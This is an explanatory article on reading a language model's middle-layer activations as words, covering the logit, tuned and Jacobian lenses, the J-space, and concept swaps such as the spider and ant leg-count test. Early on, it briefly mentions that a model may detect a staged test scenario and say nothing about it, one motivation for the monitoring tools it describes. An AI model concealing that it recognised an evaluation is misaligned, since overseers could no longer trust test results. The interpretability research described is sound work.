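# Reading concepts in the middle layers of a language model before they reach its answer

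## Layers, the residual stream and what it means to read them

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The copy contained no fruit, but when they translated the activity in the model's middle layers partway through "crookedly" into words, the top-ranked word was "orange".

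Claude is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer produces each word of its answer by passing numbers through many layers, and much of what it computes along the way never appears in the text. Researchers now have several methods for turning the activity in the middle layers into lists of words. These methods are useful to safety testers because a model may detect that a user's dose of painkiller is dangerous, or that a test scenario looks staged, and write nothing about it. It is harder to establish whether the words describe the model's computation, and the answer depends on what a layer does and what it passes to the next.

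### From text to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sonnet 4.5, for example, splits "crookedly" into pieces that include "ook" and "edly". A language model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Qwen 3.6 27B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download and inspect, has 64 layers and uses vectors with 5,120 entries, according to the model card that Mirai distributes with its compressed copy.

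Each layer holds two kinds of machinery. An attention block fetches information from earlier positions in the text. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and seems to do much of the looking up of stored facts. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, which Bau Lab's *Week 1*, the opening unit of a Northeastern University course on looking inside language models, writes as

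x₁ = x₀ + attention₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀)

for the first layer, with the same pattern at every layer above. (This simplifies a little. In most models the MLP block works on the vector after the attention block has already added to it.) The running total at each token position is the residual stream, an idea that Bau Lab traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Layers have no other way to pass results upward: whatever layer 12 works out and layer 30 needs has to travel in the residual stream.

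After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and the model makes one for each token it writes. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum.

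The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding matrix at a middle layer to score each token. Bau Lab gives the example of a model completing "Miles Davis plays the". As the layers get deeper, the top prediction changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally "trumpet". A readout is a list of tokens ranked by score. The methods that produce readouts, called "lenses", vary mainly in how they correct for the differences between a middle layer's vectors and the last layer's.

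### Why there should be anything to read

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues from first principles that the middle layers should hold partial results a person would recognise. Nothing described so far guarantees this, since a model could hold partial results only in a scrambled form or go from question to answer in one step. But a model might be asked for "(3 + 4) * 2" and answer at once, with no written working. The natural way to compute the answer goes through seven, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model takes that route, seven must exist somewhere between the layer that adds and the layer that multiplies, and the residual stream is the only place available. An intermediate is a value or concept, like this seven, that the model must work out on the way to its answer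 but does not state.

A network could also compute 3 × 2 and 4 × 2 in parallel and add the results, in which case it would hold six and eight but never seven. So the argument gives good reason to expect intermediate results of some kind, but we need experiments to find out which.

Models can work through several steps without writing any down. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested them on chained questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right when it had to answer immediately. Greenblatt also asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, a question the researcher Leo Gao posed in 2023 to test whether models would learn to combine facts silently. Greenblatt reports that Gemini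 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. The models may have memorised the answer, since the question had been public for three years, so the scores on the newly built question set are better evidence.

Estimates differ on how many reasoning steps a model can complete in one forward pass. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats each attention layer as one round of communication between positions, and following a chain of k links usually takes at least k rounds. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that a network can need fewer layers than this on symbolic puzzles. With L layers and long enough vectors, the maximum number of steps lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, which is three or four for three layers. A trained three-layer network reached the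 predicted maximum. Such fast growth is expected if the network joins links in parallel. Once one layer has connected A to B and C to D, the next can connect the two pairs. It is much less clear that a model can do this when it has to recall one fact before it knows which fact to look up next.

There are proofs of hard limits too, though they say little about models of realistic size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about applying L functions one after another. Let a transformer have L layers, H attention heads (parallel attention units) in each, d numbers per head and p bits of precision per number. On an input of size n it must fail at the task whenever

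H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

With 64 layers, the exponent is so small that the right-hand side is practically 1 for any text anyone could supply, while the left-hand side is in the thousands. The condition therefore never holds for a model like Qwen, but the general idea that each pass has a fixed number of serial steps still applies.

Beyond that budget, the model has to write out its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so all the layers can build on it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that for tasks that are serial throughout, no training method can compress the written reasoning into a few tokens. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the strongest readable concepts from Sonnet 4.5's middle layers and gave it school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.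 They interpret this to mean that the written text does part of the job of internal memory, which would also explain why the questions of most interest here are ones that a model answers without showing its work.

### Concepts as directions

An activation is just a few thousand numbers, and no single one of them stands for "orange". The working assumption in the field, usually called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. To say that an activation contains "orange" is to say that it points some way along the orange direction, and how far it points that way gives the concept's strength. An activation holding several concepts is roughly a sum:

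h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where each v is a concept's direction and each a its strength.

Nanda gives a reason to expect one stable direction per concept at each layer. Many parts of a network may produce "basketball", and many others may need it, so a shared format saves effort, as a common interface does between pieces of software. A concept that only one part writes and only one other part reads doesn't need the shared format, so a general-purpose lens may well miss it. Earlier evidence for such channels comes from *Talking Heads* (2024), which found that two language models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream that later layers then read.

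Qwen's model card lists 248,320 token embeddings, so a lens that assigns a direction to each fits 248,320 directions into 5,120 dimensions, about 48 per dimension. With more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another, and different combinations of them can add up to the same vector. For example, if three arrows of equal length start from one point on a flat page, 120 degrees apart, the first two add up to the exact reverse of the third. Someone who sees only the sum cannot tell whether it means "first plus second", "minus the third", or some other blend of all three.

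We can remove the ambiguity in the drawing by allowing no negative amounts and at most two arrows at a time, which leaves only "first plus second". Gurnee and colleagues use the same restrictions, on the grounds that only a relatively small number of their directions are strongly active at once. In a real model, the restrictions make a decomposition plausible but not certain. Related concepts have overlapping directions, so a word can rise in the list because a neighbouring concept is active.

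### Two senses of "early"

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of each model and relabelled them from 0 to 100, so L71 means 71% of the way up the model, whatever its number of layers. Checking a claim that a concept appears "dozens of layers before" the output therefore requires converting these percentages into layer counts. This is simple for models with published sizes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 12B at 48 layers and Qwen at 64.

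| Depth | Layers left in Qwen 3.6 27B (64) | Layers left in Gemma 3 12B (48) |
|---|---|---|
| L40 | 38 | 29 |
| L58 | 27 | 20 |
| L71 | 19 | 14 |
| L92 | 5 | 4 |

These conversions only describe depth, and different models may do different work at the same percentage. Sampling can also make a gradual change look sudden, because neighbouring points on a 25-point chart of a 64-layer model would be two or three layers apart.

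All of this concerns depth at a single token position. In the citrus example, the activations at "ook" yield "orange" in the middle layers and "edly", the next fragment of text, in the last few. A concept can also be readable early in the text, at a token well before the one where it matters. Nanda's example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the token "Jordan", the model has already looked up basketball, Chicago and other facts, although nothing yet indicates that the sentence will be about sport. Attention fetches the relevant fact several tokens later.

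When a layer draws on earlier tokens, it can use only what the layers below it computed there. If a conclusion first forms near the top of the stack at one token, the lower layers at the next token cannot use it unless the model writes it out as text.

Training also affects what a readout shows early in the text. A base model is a network that has only learned to predict text; a post-trained model is the same network after further training to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave both versions a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. They took a readout at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", which came before the user's request and the model's reply. The post-trained model's readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain", "now" and "feels".

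### Readable, used, reportable

If a readout ranks "orange" or "unsafe" highest, the concept may be readable, the model may use it, and the model may be able to report it. Experiments have to test each of these separately.

Readability is the easiest property to show and the easiest to over-interpret. When models translate from French to Chinese, lens readouts from the middle layers often come out in English. This doesn't establish that the model translates by way of English. Bau Lab suggests that the unembedding matrix, which is learned mostly from English text, may turn any vector into English words more readily than into words of other languages. Even if the English is really there, it could be a by-product that no later layer depends on.

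Researchers test whether the model uses a concept by changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes. An ablation removes a concept's direction. A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts, such as Spanish and French, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Gurnee and colleagues tried that swap on a model reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been readable in all three tasks, but the swap affected only the first two.

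A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks them at about the right column, which requires some record of line length, yet no numbers appear in the readout. Numbers do appear when the model is asked how long the line is. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

A concept is reportable if the model could name it when asked. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to the activations over a user's message and told the model that someone might have planted a thought. The model replied that it detected lightning, and the word had not appeared earlier in the reply. Across many concepts, it named the planted one in most trials. This result partly follows from how the directions were found. The method, called the Jacobian lens, finds directions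 by measuring what makes a model more likely to output a given word, so some match between its readouts and the model's reports is expected. The method does not guarantee that the model also reasons with those directions when answering a question about something else.

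## Three lenses that turn a layer's activity into words

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all finish by rescaling a vector with the model's final normalisation step (written "norm" below), multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, and turning the scores into probabilities with softmax. They differ in what they first do to the middle layer's activation, h. The logit lens leaves h unchanged, the tuned lens applies a map trained to predict the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens applies a map built from derivatives. The choice of map affects whether the top word names something the activation holds now or something that later layers will compute from it.

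### The logit lens

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens, which applies the last layer's decoding step directly to a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The post demonstrates this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose 1.5-billion-parameter version has 48 layers. Readouts from the lowest layers were sometimes nonsense. In higher layers, they became words of the right grammatical type, and then increasingly good guesses at the next token. After "an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive".

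A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but every readout from its middle layers would then be gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer changes them. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

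Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the logit lens assumes. If the remaining layers will add the vectors F₁, F₂ and so on, the model's real output is

softmax(W_U norm(h + F₁ + F₂ + …)),

and the logit lens sets every F to zero. That does little harm near the top of the model, where few layers remain. Lower down, the missing updates may be far from zero on average, and the way the model represents a given feature drifts from layer to layer.

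How much this matters depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differed from one about 75 times its size by only 0.0068 bits.

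A concept can also be present in a form that the logit lens doesn't show. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", so it must have kept some record of the first, but the word didn't top the lens's readout until the very last layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for the missing layers by adding a matrix A and a vector b, with a separate pair for each layer:

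tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The vector b makes up for the average of the missing updates, and A converts one layer's coordinates to the last layer's. Training adjusted both to minimise the difference between the lens's predicted probabilities and the model's final ones, measured by KL divergence. It took 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total.

The tuned lens made much better predictions than the logit lens across the models tested, and it largely removed the bias towards particular words. The features that most influenced the lens also tended to strongly influence the model's output. The tuned lens is a good tool for finding out how early a model settles on its next token.

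The tuned lens's training target is a problem for finding intermediates because A and b are trained to use anything that helps predict the final token, including statistical links between what an activation holds and what later layers usually derive from it. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as "too good at its job". They applied all three lenses to a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens's top word was "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. When the model was partway through a protein sequence, the tuned lens gave the next letter.

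They also found that in roughly the bottom third of the model, the matrix A has almost no effect on the readout. With b removed, the tuned lens gives nearly the same readout there as the logit lens. Its better predictions in those layers therefore come from b, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained map with one they calculate from the model itself. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final layer's vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h, for very small changes. For each layer ℓ they compute the average

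J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

over positions t, over t itself and all later positions t′, and over many texts. (E stands for the average.) The computation goes as follows:

1. Take 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data, and run the model on each.
2. Pick one of the numbers in the final layer's vector and add it up over all positions. Use backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to find derivatives, to calculate how this total responds to every number in every earlier activation. A token can influence only its own position and later ones, so the result for position t leaves out everything before it.
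3. Average over the positions t. This gives one row of the matrix for each layer. Repeat for every other number in the vector.
4. Average the matrices over the 1,000 sequences.

Step 2 adds up the effects on later positions, while the formula averages them. If every pair of positions counts equally and all sequences have the same length, the difference changes J only by a constant factor, which the normalisation cancels. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's activity instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

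With J in hand, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication followed by the model's usual final steps:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens. The 1,000 sequences contain 128,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what the tuned lens needed, although each sequence requires thousands of backward passes.

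Each token also gets a direction of its own at each layer, its lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* writes the score of token w before the softmax as

score(w) = ⟨J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w, h⟩ / r

where u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, Γ holds the fixed weights of the normalisation step, r is the length by which that step divides, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far h points along a direction. Since r is the same for every token, it doesn't affect the ranking. The lens vector is J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that moving an activation along this vector is also, averaged over contexts and to a first approximation, the fastest way to raise the token's score. Researchers can therefore use one vector both to measure a concept and to add or remove it, as in the swap experiments.

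Gurnee and colleagues credit earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to build a separate map for each kind of fact, such as one that leads from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The Jacobian lens instead uses a single map per layer for everything the model might say.

### The J-space

The J-space at a given layer is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of at most k lens vectors with nonnegative weights. These are the same two restrictions that settled the puzzle of the three arrows. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k no higher than 25, and they acknowledge that the number is somewhat arbitrary. Without these restrictions every activation would qualify, since the lens vectors together typically span the whole residual stream.

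The J-space is a union of cones rather than a flat subspace like a plane through the origin. Each choice of k lens vectors gives one cone, which contains every combination of those vectors with nonnegative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the point in any of these cones that is nearest to it. In practice, a search procedure called gradient pursuit finds this point approximately. The resulting list of concepts is usually less repetitive than the top of the readout, where several near-synonyms can appear together.

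The J-space component is usually a small part of the activation. Its share of the variance (the spread of activations from one text to another) differs by layer but never exceeds 10%.

The researchers expect better methods to find somewhat different vectors, so they also propose a way to compare two candidate spaces, F and G. Let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the nearest point of F. The distance between the spaces is then

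Δ(F, G) = √ E[ (d_F(x) − d_G(x))² ],

averaged over activations the model really produces. Two spaces count as close if they approximate the same activations equally well, even if they share no vectors.

### Why regression skips to the answer

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the rest of the model with a linear map, yet one gives "red" where the other gives "Mars". An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

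Suppose a middle layer represents "Mars" with strength m, and the residual stream carries it unchanged to the final layer. A later layer adds "red" with strength 4 × max(0, m − 0.5), which is zero unless m exceeds 0.5. In 90% of contexts m is 0, and in the other 10% it is 1.

Regression fits the straight line that best predicts the final strength of "red" from m. That strength is 0 whenever m is 0 and 2 whenever m is 1, so the best line passes through both points and has a slope of 2. For an activation with m = 1, regression gives "Mars" a strength of 1 and "red" a strength of 2. "Red" ranks first, even though the layer that produces it hasn't run yet.

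The Jacobian lens instead measures how much "red" would change if m changed very slightly. When m is 0, a slight increase doesn't reach the threshold, so the derivative is 0. When m is 1, the derivative is 4. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

| Method, applied at m = 1 | "Mars" | "red" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 2 | red |
| Derivative in this context only | 1 | 4 | red |
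| Derivative averaged over all contexts | 1 | 0.4 | Mars |

Nanda gives a similar explanation. Regression predicts what the model will probably represent by the last layer, given that it represents Mars now. A derivative describes the effect of representing Mars very slightly more, which isn't enough to trigger further computation. The table shows that this explanation is incomplete, because in a context where the threshold has already been passed, the derivative favours "red" even more strongly than regression does. Averaging over contexts brings "Mars" back to the top only because most of them have nothing to do with Mars. If more than a quarter of them involved Mars, "red" would rank first under the Jacobian lens too.

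Least-squares regression is also more favorable to "Mars" than the real tuned lens it stands in for. Regression keeps "Mars" at its proper strength, whereas the tuned lens is trained only to predict the output, so nothing in its training rewards preserving "Mars".

### Which lens finds the intermediate

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, and typos. For each prompt, they knew in advance which intermediate the model should compute, and it was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. They chose one position per prompt and counted the intermediate as recovered at k if the lens ranked it among the top k words at any layer. A lens's score is the area under the curve of the share recovered against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always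 ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and recovered almost nothing on the associations and the poetry. In those two sets the readout position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token would tend to show only that token.

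*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial chapter with no named author, ran the same six sets on a small model. The Jacobian lens again beat the logit lens on all six, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on the typos. Nanda's team had more mixed results with Qwen 3.6 27B, for which they had to write new prompts. They reproduced the multilingual and typo results, and counted the associations as a success despite poor scores because their dataset accepted only one answer per prompt. They could not reproduce the poetry or arithmetic results. Nanda thinks experimenter error or the weaker model could explain this, so it is unclear how far the full set of results extends beyond Claude.

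A lens could recover an intermediate without finding the direction that the model computes with. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate and measured how much the model's output changed. On the factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions changed the model's answer to the expected alternative more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions, in all three sizes of Claude model they tested. I put more weight on these results than on the readout scores, because a lens can't do well on these tests just by producing plausible words.

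The ranking reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength of the Jacobian lens. In the invented example, a lens that gives "Mars" gets the next word wrong because it has identified the intermediate concept instead. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on all later positions, so its output is not weighted toward the next word.

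This helps interpret an apparent counterexample. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was whether each lens recovered the model's own next token, on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse. A second test, on the tokens one to five places ahead, is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens is meant to capture effects on later tokens and lost there too. But most later words in ordinary text are not intermediates, and the post never tests whether either lens can recover intermediates. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

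The post does usefully show that a lens's score can be misleading. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens seemed to perform best at 7 of 11 layers. But its top words were commas, spaces and other filler, which score well on any text because they are common.

### Variants and cost

Gurnee and colleagues tried variants of the recipe that used the median instead of the mean, left out unusually large activations, or held fixed which earlier tokens the model attends to. The results were fairly similar. Aiming at the second-to-last layer and taking the mean recovered slightly more intermediates, and holding attention fixed could make the directions' causal effects larger.

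Including later positions seems to matter more. One variant counts only an activation's effect on the output at its own position, as the logit lens does. Nanda notes that such variants only mildly outperform the logit lens on the six sets, and concludes that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens. This fits the Michael Jordan example, in which "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear soon afterwards.

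However, Nanda also reports that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, even the single-position variant gives visibly better readouts than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers. The scores would largely not reflect this, because an intermediate counts if it is found at any layer, and many are still present in the later layers where the logit lens works well. So correcting for changing coordinates may help someone reading a particular layer more than the scores suggest.

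The Jacobian lens needs surprisingly few texts. With only 10 sequences, it beat both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it modestly. Each sequence contains many positions, most of them unrelated to any given concept, so even a small sample may provide much of the averaging that the invented example depends on.

This means the method needs little compute, since the number of backward passes is the number of sequences times the length of the model's vectors. Nanda's team used 25 sequences for Qwen 3.6 27B, which took 25 × 5,120 = 128,000 backward passes on short texts. They also built a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, from four sequences in about an hour on eight H200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, though they did not check it closely.

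The first few tokens of a text can have unusually large activations, so Nanda's team skipped the first four. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) skips the first 16. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from leaving out early tokens on Sonnet 4.5, but in the GPT-2 post, skipping 32 of them improved the correct token's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* also describes the standard method failing on looped models, which run the same layers several times. A lens aimed at the last pass gave unusable readouts on both models tested. Changing only the target fixed the problem.

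*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a later variant that aims to improve readouts from early layers. The R-lens keeps the model's forward pass and changes only how the derivatives flow back. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page that distributes these lenses, the backward pass treats certain scaling factors as constants, including the one in each normalisation step. The R-lens developers report that it gives clearer readouts in early layers and shows some relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses entirely.

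### What the averaging favours

Since the Jacobian lens depends so heavily on averaging, it would help to know which directions survive it. Two mathematical papers give different answers.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the Jacobian lens to regression. Let f(h) be the average of the final-layer vectors from the current position onwards, treated as a function of h. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a result known as Stein's lemma gives

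E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where Cov stands for covariance. The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope that least-squares regression would find. Under this assumption, the two methods are the same.

This seems to contradict the invented example, where the two methods gave slopes of 0.4 and 2. They differed there because m was always 0 or 1. If m were Gaussian with the same mean (0.1) and standard deviation (0.3), both methods would give a slope of about 0.36. Derivatives therefore have an advantage over regression in the example only because m is not Gaussian.

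Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption can fail. They derive a formula for the resulting gap between the Jacobian lens and regression, and treat that gap as an error. In measurements on Qwen3-8B, it was largest in early layers and shrank towards the output, which they suggest is why early readouts are poor. But the example suggests that some gap is desirable, because a Jacobian lens that matched regression exactly could also skip to the answer. The theorem is sound, but it probably doesn't explain why the lens is useful.

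Their measurements of position pairs are more informative. For each pair, they calculated how strongly a small change at one position affects the final layer at the other. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one nearby, and others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate appeared in the top ten.

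| Position pairs used for the lens (Qwen3-8B) | Average count over the six sets |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 |
| Each position with itself only | 17.07 |
| All except each position with itself | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest 10% to 20% of pairs raised the count by almost a fifth, though it did not help on the multi-step factual questions. The last two rows are slightly at odds with Nanda's point about later tokens, since dropping all effects on later positions lowered the count less than dropping the effects on a position's own output. The comparison isn't a direct test, because the table omits the logit lens and the count increases when the same intermediate shows up in more places, so a lens could score higher without finding any intermediate that the original missed.

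Ostrow and colleagues start from the fact that an average of many matrices need not resemble any of them. They computed 768 individual Jacobians for each of four open models, and the average differed visibly from the individual ones in how strongly it amplified its leading directions. To find out what the average does preserve, they take a direction v and split its total effect under the lens into three factors:

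‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the final layer's response to a small change along v. The factor ρ_τ(v), between 0 and 1, is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions in the same text. It is high if the response changes little from token to token, as it might for a document's topic, and low if the response keeps changing, as it might for a word's part of speech. The factor ρ_c(v), also between 0 and 1, is the fraction that remains after averaging over different texts. A direction with a large effect that reverses in half of all contexts would contribute nothing, while one with a weak but steady effect would still contribute.

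The equation follows from how the factors are defined, so it holds for any model. It describes the directions that J amplifies most, and each token's lens vector is a weighted mixture of these directions. None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues use this to prove that a direction prominent in the lens can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the activations' variance.

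The proof uses only two directions. Changes along the first always have the same effect on the output. Changes along the second have an equally large effect, but its sign flips from one token to the next and differs at random between contexts. This effect averages to zero, so the lens keeps only the first direction. If the activations have variance β along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first explains β/(1 + β) of the total variance. With β = 0.01, that is about 1%. Swapping the two variances raises it to about 99% without changing the lens.

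This makes it less surprising that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, since a component with a small share of the variance can have a large effect on what the model says. However, the proof doesn't predict the 10%, because it is equally consistent with a share of 90%.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, whose persistence, speed of change and dependence on context they could adjust. The Jacobian lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every case, including every training run in which the team varied persistence. The models were tiny and the task was easy, and nobody has yet shown that the same three factors determine which concepts appear in a large model's readouts.

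If they do, the lens will tend to miss anything whose effect changes quickly from word to word or depends on an unusual context. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for effects that change quickly. These replace the plain average over later positions with weights that rise and fall at a chosen frequency, so a high frequency picks out effects that alternate between tokens. In the small models, adjusting the frequency brought out the faster-changing variables as predicted. Ostrow and colleagues suggest the same approach could recover syntax from a language model.

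## The unstated middle step of a factual question

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude this prompt, the Jacobian lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". When they then swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activations at every token position, the model's top answer became "6", the number of legs on an ant.

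The swap is much better evidence that the model uses "spider" than the readout is, because choosing "ant" fixed the expected answer in advance. An edit that only damaged the model could easily have stopped it from answering "8", but would have been unlikely to produce an ant's leg count.

### How a swap works

A swap needs only the lens vectors of two words: the source word s that the activation h already contains, and the target word t that will replace it. Put side by side, the two vectors form a matrix V. The procedure has three steps:

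1. Measure how much of each vector the activation contains: c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. This gives two numbers, c_s and c_t.
2. Exchange the two numbers. Call the result σ(c).
3. Put the exchanged amounts back: h_new = h + α V(σ(c) − c), where α is the strength of the swap, normally 1.

Suppose an activation has only three entries, and the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" have length 1 and point along the first two axes. The activation (3, 0.5, 2) then holds 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". The swap turns it into (0.5, 3, 2). The third entry, which stands for everything else the model is representing, stays the same. At double strength (α = 2), the changes of −2.5 and +2.5 become −5 and +5, and the result is (−2, 5.5, 2), which points away from "spider".

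Real lens vectors overlap, which is why the first step uses a pseudoinverse. If the vector for "ant" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would be (3.3, 0.4, 2). Its inner product with the "ant" vector is 2.3, far more than 0.5, because the "spider" vector points partly along the "ant" vector. The pseudoinverse separates the two and recovers 3 and 0.5.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

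h_new = h + α (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap moves the activation along the line from one lens vector to the other, and how far it moves depends on how much more of the source than the target the activation originally held. If it held 0.6 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap would hardly change it. A failed swap can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or just that the lens vector captures little of it.

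### How often it works

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, which require the model to chain two facts. For each prompt, they replaced the true middle step with a random one from the same category, and counted the swap as a success if the model's top answer became the one implied by the replacement. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

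Deleting concepts, as in the test with school mathematics, also disrupted these prompts. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of them correctly, but it got almost none right when the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over the widest band of layers, keeping the vectors for any words the model was about to say.

These experiments all use lens vectors, so they can't establish whether the model's own representation of "spider" works the same way. For a second set of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each middle step without the lens. For "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the middle steps. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of 25 lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about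 10% to 15% of the vector's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of prompts where the new answer came top |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the independent vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
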